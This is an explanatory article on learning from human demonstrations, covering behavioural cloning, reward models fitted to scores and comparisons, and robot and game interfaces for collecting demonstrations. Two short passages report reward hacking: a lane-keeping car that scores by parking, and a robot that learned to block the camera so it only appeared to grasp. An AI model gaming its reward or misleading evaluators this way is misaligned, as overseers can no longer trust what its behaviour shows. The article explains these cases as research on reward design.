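# Learning from human demonstrations: training policies and reward models

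## What a demonstration is and how it can train an agent

Learning from demonstration trains a computer program by showing it how a person does a task. The person drives a car, plays a video game, guides a robot arm or writes an answer to a question, and a computer records each situation and what the person did in it. Engineers can then train the program to copy the person's actions. Alternatively, they can train a second program to score behaviour, treating the person's as the best available, and let the first program practise until it scores well.

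Learning from demonstrations suits tasks that people can do well but struggle to specify. Driving is a common example, because a driver has to balance speed, comfort and distance to the car in front. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as a case where this trade-off may be hard to write down, though an expert can demonstrate it.

### The basic terms, with a car as the example

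Suppose a program has to keep a car in its lane using only the steering. Ten times a second, it receives a *state*, which consists of the car's distance from the middle of the lane and the direction the car is pointing. It returns an *action*, a steering angle. The car moves, and the next state arrives. A program that acts this way is an *agent*. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the drive to its end, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, such as the twenty steps in two seconds of driving.

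The *policy* is the rule that picks the action, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Researchers write it π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. If the car is half a metre too far to the right, a policy might give a probability of 0.8 to a slight left turn and 0.2 to going straight. Running the policy on a road or in a simulator produces the agent's own trajectory, called a *rollout*. Real agents seldom receive the whole state. For instance, a camera image leaves out whatever is behind the car. Santana (2025) notes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that the usual algorithms still run on such partial observations but may perform less well, and that adding the last few observations to the input partly makes up for this.

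A *reward* is a number attached to each step. For lane-keeping, a designer might give +1 for every step within half a metre of the middle and −100 for leaving the road. *Reinforcement learning* improves the policy by trial and error: the agent drives, the rewards come in, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high totals more probable. The total, or *return*, usually counts later rewards for less:

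$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If every step earns 1 and γ is 0.9, Santana calculates, even an endless drive has a return of only 10.

Writing a reward is harder than the lane example suggests. If the program also controls the speed, a car parked in the middle of the lane collects +1 at every step, the same as one that takes its passenger home. This is *reward hacking*, behaviour that scores highly under the training reward but fails the intended task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) raised the same worry about a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. They warned that a simple reward that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that satisfies the reward but not the person. A demonstration lets the person convey the task without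 writing a reward.

### Demonstrative feedback

Researchers treat demonstrations as one kind of human feedback among several. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-Blender*, a paper on an interface for collecting such feedback, define *demonstrative feedback* as a reference of optimal behaviour that a person provides for the agent to imitate. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, add that a demonstration does not depend on any particular trajectory of the agent's. In their notation

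$$\mathcal{F}_{demo}(\Xi) = \bar{\xi}, \qquad \bar{\xi} \sim \pi_e$$

where Ξ is the set of all possible trajectories, and the demonstration ξ̄ comes from an expert policy π_e that maximises the reward the person has in mind.

A demonstrator drives the car and need never have seen the agent drive it. Other kinds of feedback respond to something the agent has done. To rate the agent, a person watches a clip of its driving and scores it, say, 6 out of 10. To make a comparison, they watch two clips and pick the better one. To make a correction, they see the car drift towards the verge and supply better steering for that moment.

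This independence has a practical drawback. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) class demonstrations as "hypothetical" feedback, meaning that the person makes up the behaviour instead of reacting to it, and warn that this behaviour may not resemble what the agent's own policy produces. For example, a recording of a careful driver may show none of the mistakes that a half-trained program often makes.

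The definition also sets a high standard for the demonstrator. A comparison implies only that one clip earns at least as much reward as another. For a demonstration ξ_d, the 2025 paper by Metz and colleagues requires r(ξ_d) ≥ r(ξ) for every trajectory ξ in Ξ, which means that no possible drive is better. This is an idealisation, because real drivers get tired and cut corners. The 2024 framework of Metz and colleagues allows for this by giving instructive feedback a value of 1 if one assumes it is optimal and a lower value if one is less confident in it.

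### Two uses for the same recording

In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz and colleagues describe two uses of a demonstration. One is to fit the policy directly to the demonstrated actions with supervised learning. The other is to give the demonstrated behaviour the highest possible reward and use it to help train a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour in place of the person.

Copying, which researchers call *behavioural cloning*, needs little beyond the recording. Each step becomes a training example, with the state as the input and the person's action as the correct answer, so ten minutes of driving at ten steps a second yields 6,000 examples. The agent does not have to drive during training, and the network can steer once training ends. A film of the road that leaves out the steering wheel is not enough, because it lacks the actions the network must learn to predict. The main weakness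 of copying is compounding error, in which small mistakes grow as they carry the car into situations that no demonstration covers.

Learning a reward from the same drive takes more data and a further round of training. The data must include driving that should score lower, because a reward model trained only on the demonstration, labelled with the top score, could fit that label perfectly by giving everything the top score. Metz and colleagues used random behaviour for this contrast in their 2025 experiments. The finished model only scores driving, so engineers still have to use reinforcement learning to train a policy that steers, with the model's scores in place of a hand-written reward.

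In the 2025 experiments, which used simulated walking bodies and similar tasks, expert programs stood in for people, and each dataset held 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps. Metz and colleagues report that fitting a reward model took 10 to 30 minutes, and that reinforcement learning with a learned reward took about an hour for a million steps in the simulator. On a real road, at ten steps a second, a million steps would take about 28 hours, and the agent would drive badly for much of that time. The researchers also trained policies by behavioural cloning on the demonstration datasets, as a baseline, so the same recordings can be used both to train a policy directly and to fit a reward model.

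A reward model takes extra work, but it can score driving that the demonstrator never did, including recoveries from mistakes. However, Metz and colleagues considered their learned rewards well defined only for behaviour like that in the training data, and did not expect agents trained on them to surpass the experts easily.

### How a reward model learns from scores and pairs

A reward model r̂ takes a state and an action and returns a number. People usually judge whole segments, so training sums the model's outputs over each segment and compares the total with the human label. The form of the label determines the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes.

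If the label is a score, the loss is the squared error. For n segments with human scores v₁ to vₙ,

$$L_{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(v_i - \sum_{t}\hat{r}(s_t^i, a_t^i)\Big)^2$$

Suppose a person rates a clip at 8 and the model's predictions for its twenty steps add up to 6. The clip adds (8 − 6)² = 4 to the training loss, and training adjusts the network to move the sum towards 8. If the clip were a demonstration and so given the top score of 10, the same predictions would add (10 − 6)² = 16.

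If the label is a choice between two segments, there is no target number to aim at. The usual solution is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, derives it in two steps. Each item has a hidden strength p > 0, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = eʳ, allows the score to be any number, positive or negative. With the summed rewards R₁ and R₂ of two segments as the scores, the probability that a person prefers segment 1 is

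$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

The loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice.

If a segment of good driving has a summed reward of 3 and a segment of swerving has a summed reward of 1, the model's probability that a person prefers the good driving is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or about 20.1 / 22.8 = 0.88. If the person does prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.88, about 0.13. If the person prefers the swerving, the loss is −ln 0.12, about 2.1, and training pushes strongly to raise the swerving's sum and lower the good driving's. Two equal sums give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69 whichever segment the person chooses. When a demonstration is paired with contrast behaviour, nobody needs to be asked, because the demonstration is already labelled as the preferred one.

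The formula uses only the difference between the sums, so sums of 103 and 101 also give 0.88. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences and advises against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before using them in reinforcement learning. They compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins and the absolute level is arbitrary. A constant added to the reward of every step cancels out only when the segments are of equal length. Adding 1 per step raises the sum for a 50-step segment by 50 and the sum for a 20-step segment by 20, which changes the prediction.

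People also make mistakes, even about clips that differ enormously, but in the formula the chance of a wrong answer approaches zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the predicted probability in the driving example from 0.88 to 0.84, and no gap can push it above 0.95. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip. The basic formula has changed little since. *PrefMoE* (2026), a paper on robust learning from preferences, starts from the same probability and loss.

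### Where the two uses came from

Copying a human driver goes back to work on a van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau presented the first version of the van's steering network, which he trained on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each labelled with the correct steering. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. Pomerleau planned to train it on a human's driving but had not yet done so.

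Pomerleau's 1991 paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes a network that learned to steer a van from a human driver's example. The network took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image as input and had 5 hidden units, 30 output units for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and about 5,000 connections. A person drove at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes while the network trained on each image and the driver's steering at that moment. Afterwards the network could drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not seen.

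Pomerleau had already noticed that a driver who stays in the middle of the road never shows how to get back there. His software therefore shifted every image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusted the steering answer to match. The network could then learn to recover without anyone having to swerve.

Inferring a reward from behaviour has a separate origin. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the usual problem by starting with optimal behaviour and looking for the reward it maximises. They found that a large set of rewards always fits, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which every behaviour is equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect knowledge of the optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

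Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell chose one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. They also preferred simple rewards and, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, used a penalty that pushed the reward to zero in all but a few states. Abbeel and Ng then assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained neural reward models for Atari games and simulated robots without hand-made features, but they used no demonstrations and instead fitted the models to people's comparisons of clips of the agent's behavior.

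## Building an interface for demonstrations

An interface for demonstrations has to let a person perform the task and turn their movements into the agent's own actions. An interface for rating behaviour needs only a video and a slider, and the same slider works for a car, a walking robot or an Atari game because a rating is always one number. Suppose each action of a robot arm consists of seven numbers: three to move the gripper, three to turn it and one to open or close it. A demonstration of twenty steps then consists of 140 numbers, while a rating for a clip of the same length is a single number.

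In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz and colleagues provide a rating slider, which a researcher can set to two levels or to a finer scale, and a screen on which people drag episodes into order of quality. For demonstrations and corrections, however, the researcher has to plug in a module for the particular environment. The paper's example is BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent moves from square to square to reach items. When the agent makes an unnecessary turn, the person clicks on that point in the trajectory and picks a better action. The person can use the same control to demonstrate from scratch how to reach the next item. One control is enough because the agent has only a few possible moves and the grid world changes only when the agent moves.

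The software then converts every input into one record format. A record holds the behaviour (a state, a segment or an episode), the person's score or action, and details such as the time and the user's ID. The software stores each demonstration as a new trajectory. Another component chooses which episodes people see. For example, it can pick them at random, show them in order of increasing quality, or select those where the current reward model makes large errors. *RLHF-Blender* was a prototype, and its developers had not yet tested it in a large user study.

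### Turning human input into the agent's actions

A text box is enough for collecting demonstrations for a language model, whose actions are words. Atari games need a keyboard and a short list of actions. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) uses 18 actions and counts "up and fire" as separate from "up" or "fire" alone. An interface that registered only one key at a time would miss these combinations.

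Robots are harder, since a person's hand seldom starts where the gripper does. Interfaces therefore often copy the change in the hand's position instead of the position itself. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FOMI*, a paper on a scissor-shaped handheld device, calculate the gripper's target at time t as

$$T^{robot}_t = T^{robot}_0\,\big(T^{device}_0\big)^{-1}\,T^{device}_t$$

where each pose T combines a position and an orientation, and time 0 is the start of the recording. If the device moves 10 cm forward from its starting point, the gripper's target moves 10 cm forward from its own. Rayyan, Gilles and Cui (2026), in *TeleDex*, apply the same idea to a phone in the user's hand. They also let the user scale the movement, so that 10 cm of hand movement can become 5 cm of gripper movement for delicate work.

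A person's arm may reach its limit before the robot's does. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), the robot followed the user's hand only while the hand was closed. Users could open their hand, move it back to a comfortable position and close it again, much as people lift a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. For some simulated bodies, there may be no mapping that lets a person demonstrate at all.

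### Showing the person what the agent will observe

A person standing beside a robot can look around the gripper, while the policy may receive only images from a camera on the robot's wrist. If the person reacts to something the camera doesn't show, the recording will pair similar images with different actions, and the policy cannot learn which action to take when. *DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave operators a monitor showing the wrist camera's images. This helps, but operators can still look directly at the robot.

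Recordings can also include things that will be absent when the policy runs. In *KineDex* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), people guided a robot hand by wearing it like a glove, so the front camera filmed them too. The researchers used software to cut the person out of each frame and fill in the background. Across nine tasks, including picking up an egg and squeezing toothpaste onto a brush, policies trained on the edited images succeeded in 134 of 180 trials, while those trained on the unedited images failed all 180.

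### Speed, resets and recording

Atari games normally run at 60 frames per second. People take about 250 milliseconds on average to respond to what they see, according to *AGIL* (2018), a paper on learning from players' key presses and eye movements. In that time the game advances 15 frames, so a full-speed recording pairs many actions with a later frame than the one that prompted them. For the dataset *Atari-HEAD* (2019), in which four people played 20 games, the researchers paused the game at every frame until the player pressed a key. Players could also hold a key down to run the game at 20 frames per second, a speed that *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) describes as comfortable for most players.

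Designers working with a real robot can't pause events such as a cup falling, so they can only reduce the delay between the person's movement and the robot's. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, one camera-based system responded so late that users struggled to tap a key on a computer keyboard, and the same letter often appeared several times.

Each demonstration also needs a starting state. A simulator can return to any saved state, so a person can show what to do from the exact point where an agent went wrong. On a real robot, someone has to put the objects back. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, marked the starting positions and switched devices after every ten demonstrations to keep conditions similar across devices. In a simulated task, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, placed a mug at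 a random position and angle before every attempt. They restarted an attempt whenever the hand tracker failed and the arm moved in a way the person had not commanded.

The recorder must then match each action to the right observation, even though the sensors run at different rates. The device in *FOMI* takes 100 images, 120 position readings and 200 gripper readings per second, and timestamps them all with the same clock. Shen and colleagues sample this data 80 times per second, picking the reading from each sensor that is nearest in time, so an image is normally within 5 milliseconds of the sampling time. If consecutive images are more than 20 milliseconds apart, they assume a frame was lost and discard the whole episode.

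### Plausible and feasible demonstrations

A demonstration can satisfy all these requirements and still show something the robot cannot do. *Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations* (Praveena, Subramani et al., 2019) distinguishes two conditions. A *plausible* demonstration uses a strategy within the robot's abilities, and a *feasible* one follows a path the robot can execute. For example, a person may turn a block over by rolling it between their fingers, which is implausible for a robot with a two-finger gripper. Pinching the block and twisting the wrist is plausible, but infeasible if the path would bend the robot's arm past a joint limit. Software can often find a nearby path the arm can follow. Repairing an implausible demonstration is harder, because it requires a new strategy.

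When a person moves the robot itself, by hand or by remote control, the demonstration is both plausible and feasible, but a demonstration with bare hands may be neither. As a compromise, Praveena and colleagues built a pair of tongs with force sensors and markers for motion-tracking cameras. They asked 24 novices to stack foam blocks and Lego bricks with their bare hands, with the tongs, by guiding a robot arm by hand, and by controlling the arm remotely with a VR controller. The average times were 44 seconds with bare hands, 73 with the tongs, 319 by guiding the arm and 715 by remote control. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the scores were 17, 24, 48 and 64, in the same order.

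People mostly flipped the block inside the hand when they used bare hands, but with the tongs they twisted the whole arm, as the robot would have to. The researchers think this explains why the tongs were slower. They tracked only the back of the bare hand, so the bare-hand recordings, which were the fastest, lacked the finger positions a robot would need. They did not train a policy.

### Which devices record the robot's actions

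A policy has to produce commands, such as "move the gripper 2 cm down". Some devices record these commands directly, but others record only movements, so researchers must infer the commands.

| Device | What the person moves | What the recording contains | What researchers must infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick, SpaceMouse, VR controller or phone | A controller | The robot's commands | Nothing further |
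| Leader arm | A second arm like the robot's | The robot's commands | Nothing further |
| Kinesthetic teaching | The robot itself | The robot's positions, sometimes forces | The commands, above all during contact |
| Handheld gripper | A tool like the robot's gripper | The tool's position and opening | The arm movements that would reproduce them |
| Body-worn camera | Their own hands | Video, sometimes with hand tracking | Hand positions if untracked, and all robot actions |

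Remote control, or teleoperation, is the simplest case because the computer can save each command as it sends it, but the control devices have their own problems. With a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller, the operator can move and turn the gripper in every direction with one hand. In tests of a two-armed robot, *AhaRobot* (2025) found that operators using one confused the directions when they switched between the cameras on the robot's head and wrist. They completed one task in only 44.4% of attempts. With a leader arm, the robot copies the joint angles of a second arm, and the person can feel its joint limits. The early prototype in *AhaRobot* often got stuck in certain wrist positions, and someone had to free it by hand.

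Kinesthetic teaching records where the robot went, but the motors were not following any commands at the time. Li and colleagues recovered the commands by putting the objects back and having the robot repeat the movement. At each moment, the action was the difference between the recorded position of the gripper and its current one:

$$a_t = p^{demo}_t - p_t$$

The replay also produced images without the demonstrator's hand in the way.

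This works well in free space and poorly when the robot has to push. A robot finger pressed against a table is in the same position whether the person pushes gently or hard, so a command to return to that position may produce no force at all. Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by measuring the force at each fingertip and training the policy to predict it. The robot then aims for a point slightly inside the object,

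$$x_{target} = x + K f$$

where x is the finger's current position, f the predicted force and K a constant that the researchers tune. The object blocks the finger, which keeps pressing. Without this step, the same policies succeeded in 17% of trials instead of 74%.

A handheld gripper needs no robot during recording, so people can use it anywhere. The recordings also suit more than one robot. Shen and colleagues trained a policy to open a zipped pouch from 25 handheld demonstrations, and it worked in 68% of trials on a second model of robot with the same gripper and camera.

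Video from body-worn cameras leaves the most to infer. *EgoAVFlow* (2026) estimates the positions of the hand's joints in each frame, converts them into an equivalent gripper position, and uses the gripper position in the next frame as the action. *HumanEgo* (2026), which uses recordings from camera glasses, also replaces the person's arm in the video with a virtual gripper. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment on the effect of such conversions. Training directly on human video gave a success rate of 3%. Adding a component for robot actions raised it to 43%, and the full conversion, including physical correction in a simulator, raised it to 51%.

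### Ease of use and speed of collection

Most of the experiments found guiding a robot by hand easier and faster than controlling it remotely. Vanc and colleagues had eight people teach a robot to pick up a peg, touch a measuring point with a probe and wrap a cable around a fixture. The participants recorded 168 demonstrations by guiding the arm, with a joystick and with hand gestures. The robot then replayed nearly all of them at least three times, with the following success rates:

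| Task | Guiding by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Measuring with a probe | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Wrapping a cable | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |

The joystick did best on the peg task, where the robot could grasp the peg from above with little turning of the wrist. On the other two tasks, hand guidance succeeded slightly more often and was much faster. A cable demonstration took about 24 seconds with hand guidance and more than a minute with the joystick or gestures. Participants found hand guidance less mentally demanding than the joystick, though the joystick was physically easier.

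The gap was much wider in *KineDex*, which used a robot hand with several fingers. Zhang and colleagues compared hand guidance with remote control through a VR headset on five tasks, with 20 attempts at each. The operator succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts by hand and 39 of 100 by remote control. Remote control was nearly as good for picking up a bottle, with 19 successes, but the operator never managed to plug in a charger with it. In another task, the operator often crushed the paper cup because remote control gave no sense of touch. These figures count successful demonstrations, and the researchers did not report training policies on the remote-control recordings, so the experiment does not show how much worse such policies would be.

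Kim and colleagues combined the two methods. The user guides the robot's arm with one hand, while a webcam tracks the fingers of the other and the robot's fingers copy them. Ten newcomers tried five tasks, including pulling out a Jenga block and wiping a whiteboard, with two or three minutes for each. They produced 481 successful demonstrations this way, 151 with the phone system from *TeleDex*, and 28 with a system that tracked the arm and hand by camera. They rated the new method less mentally demanding but more physically demanding.

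Rayyan and colleagues, who developed the phone system, found in their own tests that five people picked up objects and opened drawers in a simulator faster with the phone than with a SpaceMouse or a keyboard. But seven other people using the phone to control a real robot averaged 74 seconds for six pick-and-place moves, which took a person 23 seconds by hand.

*KineDex*, *DexDirect*, *TeleDex* and *FOMI* each tested their own interface on at most ten people and found it the best overall. The size of these advantages may not carry over to other laboratories. Vanc and colleagues also used their own gesture system, but it came last on two of the three tasks. *Static Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of remote-control devices mostly used static tasks, so they provide little evidence about catching or following a moving object.

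Ease of use over a few demonstrations also doesn't reliably predict which interface people will prefer for longer work. Li and colleagues had 12 students try hand guidance and two forms of remote control, a VR controller and a SpaceMouse. The students needed less practice with hand guidance and found it less mentally demanding and less frustrating. But most would have chosen remote control to collect a large dataset, because moving the arm by hand is tiring and every recording made that way needs a replay.

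### Success of the trained policies

Li and colleagues tested which device's recordings train the best policy. One demonstrator recorded 100 demonstrations per device for each of three tasks. The researchers trained every policy with the same algorithm and tested each one 20 times. Hand guidance gave the best policies for turning a glass upside down and, by a large margin, for opening a drawer.

It fell behind on the third task, pressing the pump of a hand sanitiser bottle. When the robot first replayed the recorded positions, it dispensed no sanitiser. The researchers then replayed the movement with a correction for the earlier error, and the robot completed the task. However, the policy learned from the corrected actions, which were jerky. A force sensor would have allowed a cleaner fix, but the researchers did not have one.

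On the drawer and glass tasks, hand guidance produced more consistent actions, while remote control covered a wider range of positions. Li and colleagues therefore mixed a small number of hand-guided demonstrations with a larger number from the VR controller. They report that the best mixtures outperformed single-device data by 20% on average. The advantage over the best single device could be much smaller. On the glass task, policies trained on 100 mixed demonstrations succeeded 75% of the time, against 70% for 100 hand-guided ones, a difference of one trial in 20.

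People without robotics experience may give better demonstrations with their own hands than by controlling a robot. *Hand2Robot* (2026) describes a system that records a person's hand movements and converts them into robot data. Novices made 20 demonstrations with each interface, and policies trained on them succeeded in 86.7% of trials with the new system, 45.6% with a SpaceMouse and 12.2% with a VR controller. Every participant used the new system last, so part of its lead may come from practising the task with the other two.

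*FOMI* directly compares speed and policy success, because its handheld device can either record demonstrations on its own or control a robot. Three operators without robot experience used it to pick up potato chips, insert a tube, wash a dish and open a pouch. In ten minutes they averaged 17.8 successful demonstrations without a robot and 8.4 by remote control. They averaged 13.8 with an older handheld gripper, 7.1 with a leader arm and 3.4 with a VR controller. But policies trained on 25 remote-control demonstrations per task succeeded in 70.5% of trials, compared with 42.0% for those trained on 25 recorded without a robot. Shen and colleagues suggest that the remote-control data worked better because they show the actual robot and its movements.

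More handheld data narrows the gap. Training on 50 handheld demonstrations per task gave 59.1%, and training on 100 gave 78.4%. At the average speeds, 50 handheld demonstrations take about 28 minutes to record, and 25 by remote control take about 30. For about half an hour of recording per task, remote control produced the better policy despite being half as fast. These times exclude resetting the objects. The handheld device also has the advantage that people can use it without a robot.

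The picture on the operator's screen can affect how often the operator succeeds. Yamaguchi and colleagues asked 18 novices to put a mug in a box with a simulated robot hand, in three groups of six that each made 600 attempts. The first group saw the hand's real shape and succeeded 320 times. The second saw only 11 coloured points, at the fingertips and finger joints, which did not block the view of the mug, and succeeded 352 times. The third saw the same points, but with only the thumb and index finger in colour, and succeeded 441 times. Four experts, who saw the real shape, succeeded in 360 of 400 attempts.

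The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations from each group. When the policy observed a three-dimensional scan of the scene and the robot's joint positions, demonstrations from the group with the most successes produced the worst policy. It placed the mug within 20 seconds in 46.3% of trials, compared with 54.0% for the policy from the group that saw all the points in colour. When the policy instead observed the points on the hand and two more on the mug, the same demonstrations produced the best policy, which succeeded in 57.3% of trials. It led the next group's policy by only one percentage point, but by 14 points when the limit was ten seconds. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that designers should choose the operator's display and the policy's input together.

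## Tasks that people cannot demonstrate

Some bodies and controls are too hard for a person to operate well enough to complete even one demonstration. In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz and colleagues warn that demonstrations may be infeasible in continuous control, where an action is a set of numbers instead of a choice from a short list. Whether a person can demonstrate a task depends heavily on the control interface, so a team that fails with one interface has to decide whether to build another or teach the agent without demonstrations.

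### Why simulated bodies are hard to control

Researchers often test learning methods on simulated bodies that have to run or walk. *Half Cheetah*, a page in the documentation of the Gymnasium test library, describes a flat robot with one front leg and one back leg. Each action consists of six torques, one for each thigh, shin and foot. The simulator needs a new action every 0.05 seconds, so an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 50 seconds and takes 6,000 numbers. The human-like figure in *Humanoid* needs 17 torques every 0.015 seconds, or 17,000 numbers for 15 seconds of walking. The two thumbsticks of a game controller supply four numbers at a time, too few to set every torque separately for either body.

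People also never consciously choose torques. A torque is a twisting force, and the movement it causes depends on how fast the joint is already turning, how much weight is on the leg and whether the foot is touching the ground. Joint angles are easier to think about. In *MoCapAct* (2022), a dataset for a simulated human body with 56 joints, each action is a set of target angles, and a built-in controller works out the torques. The usual rule for such a controller is

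$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{target} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

where q is the joint's current angle, q̇ is its speed, and k_p and k_d are constants. If a knee is at 30 degrees and the target is 40, the first term pushes it towards the target, and the second slows it down as it moves.

Keeping the Humanoid upright leaves little time to react. Its torso starts about 1.4 metres high, and the episode ends if it drops below 1 metre. If the legs gave way completely, the torso would fall that far in about 0.29 seconds, barely longer than a person's reaction time of about 0.25 seconds. Real robots have a similar problem. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out that the body and its surroundings keep moving while a system senses and computes, so a sensible target can be out of date before the robot acts on it.

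Pausing the simulator at every step, as researchers have done with Atari games, would remove the time pressure, but entering the torques for 15 seconds of walking would still take 4.7 hours at one second per number. The person would also still have to know the right torques.

### Four obstacles with different remedies

Sometimes a person has the skill but no usable control device. Someone who knows how to walk can't use 17 sliders to make the Humanoid walk, and practice is unlikely to help much. They need an interface that uses the skill they already have, such as one that tracks their body.

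In other cases the device is adequate but the person is unskilled. Practice, a more experienced operator or a slower simulator may then be enough.

A third obstacle is that some robots' bodies have no human counterpart. The Half Cheetah has no arms and only one leg at each end, so there is no obvious way to map a person's movements onto it. When such a robot handles objects, researchers can try to make it reproduce what the person did to the object instead of how the person moved.

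Finally, there are tasks that no person can do well with any device. The Half Cheetah has to run as fast as possible, and a human operator may never find its fastest gait. But forward speed is easy to measure, so engineers can use it as the reward and train without demonstrations. If nobody can write down a suitable reward, people may still be able to judge the results.

### Judging behaviour that nobody can perform

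People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't produce. Christiano and colleagues used this to argue for learning from comparisons. Their example of something hard to demonstrate was controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. They then taught a backflip to the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three motors.

The Hopper began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The researchers trained several reward models to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy to increase the models' average score. As the policy improved, the person compared newer clips, mostly pairs on which the reward models disagreed. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the Hopper could flip, land upright and repeat.

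OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, reports that the Hopper practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. That worked too, but they found the result much less elegant than the backflip learned from human feedback. With 800 comparisons, they taught the Half Cheetah to move forward on one leg.

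The researchers gave the feedback for these new behaviours themselves and judged the results by eye. They did not compare this with people trying to control the Hopper, so the experiment is good evidence that judging can work but little evidence that demonstrating would fail. They could measure performance more reliably on eight standard simulated tasks, because each had a known reward. Training on 700 human comparisons per task gave results close to those of training on the reward itself. Contractors unfamiliar with the method made the comparisons for six of the eight tasks.

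Human comparisons don't specify torques, so the policy has to find the right movements by trial and error. The reward model must also be able to represent what people are judging. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the Hopper learned a double backflip from 300 human comparisons. It did not learn the double backflip with a reward model that scored each step separately, because the score for a landing depends on how many rotations came before it.

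Human comparisons stop working when viewers can't tell good behaviour from bad. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Adding thick white lines to the picture helped viewers judge depth and fixed the problem. In the Atari game Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human comparisons, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game may be confusing. The standard simulated tasks also penalise large torques, but the researchers removed this penalty because viewers can't see torque.

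Rating each action separately would not help. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that it is hard to tell whether a single action is good when the body has many joints and a non-human shape. People find it more natural to compare whole stretches of behaviour.

### Mapping human movement onto another body

Researchers who still want demonstrations can record a person's own movements and convert them for the robot, a process called *motion retargeting*. Motion capture supplies the person's joint angles and speeds at each moment but not the actions that would make another body move the same way. *MoCapAct* therefore trained expert policies to follow each recorded clip in the simulator and released their rollouts as the dataset, so all the actions in it come from the trained policies.

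Forces are missing as well, which matters most when the robot handles objects. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* that a robot hand can't simply replay human hand motion, because its different shape requires different contacts. Touching the object where the person did isn't enough either. In one example, a person opens a box with a thumb under the lid. A reward for touching nearly the same spot led the robot to touch a surface at almost a right angle to the one the thumb had pushed, so its push would move the lid in a different direction.

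Zhu and colleagues instead compare what the contacts can do to the object. A force f at point p on the object produces a *wrench*, which combines the force with its turning effect:

$$w = \begin{bmatrix} f \\ p \times f \end{bmatrix}$$

The robot earns reward when its contacts can produce a similar range of forces and torques to the person's, even if it uses fewer fingers or touches different places. The strength of the person's grip is unknown, so the comparison assumes a standard amount of force, and reinforcement learning has to find forces that work. The average success rate was 82% on 1,831 simulated tasks, but the criterion for success was loose. An object could be almost 15 centimetres and 40 degrees off its demonstrated position and orientation and still count.

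The mapping is harder when the robot has no equivalent of human joints. Yoo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Force-Aware Retargeting from Virtual Human Demos to Soft Robot Policies*, used a hand with soft fingers that bend when air fills their chambers. They had people handle virtual objects, which let them record contact forces, and shared out the robot's fingers according to the load on each human finger. If human finger r carried a total load of F_r and n_r robot fingers take its place, the method solves

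$$\min_{\{n_r\}}\ \max_r \frac{F_r}{n_r}$$

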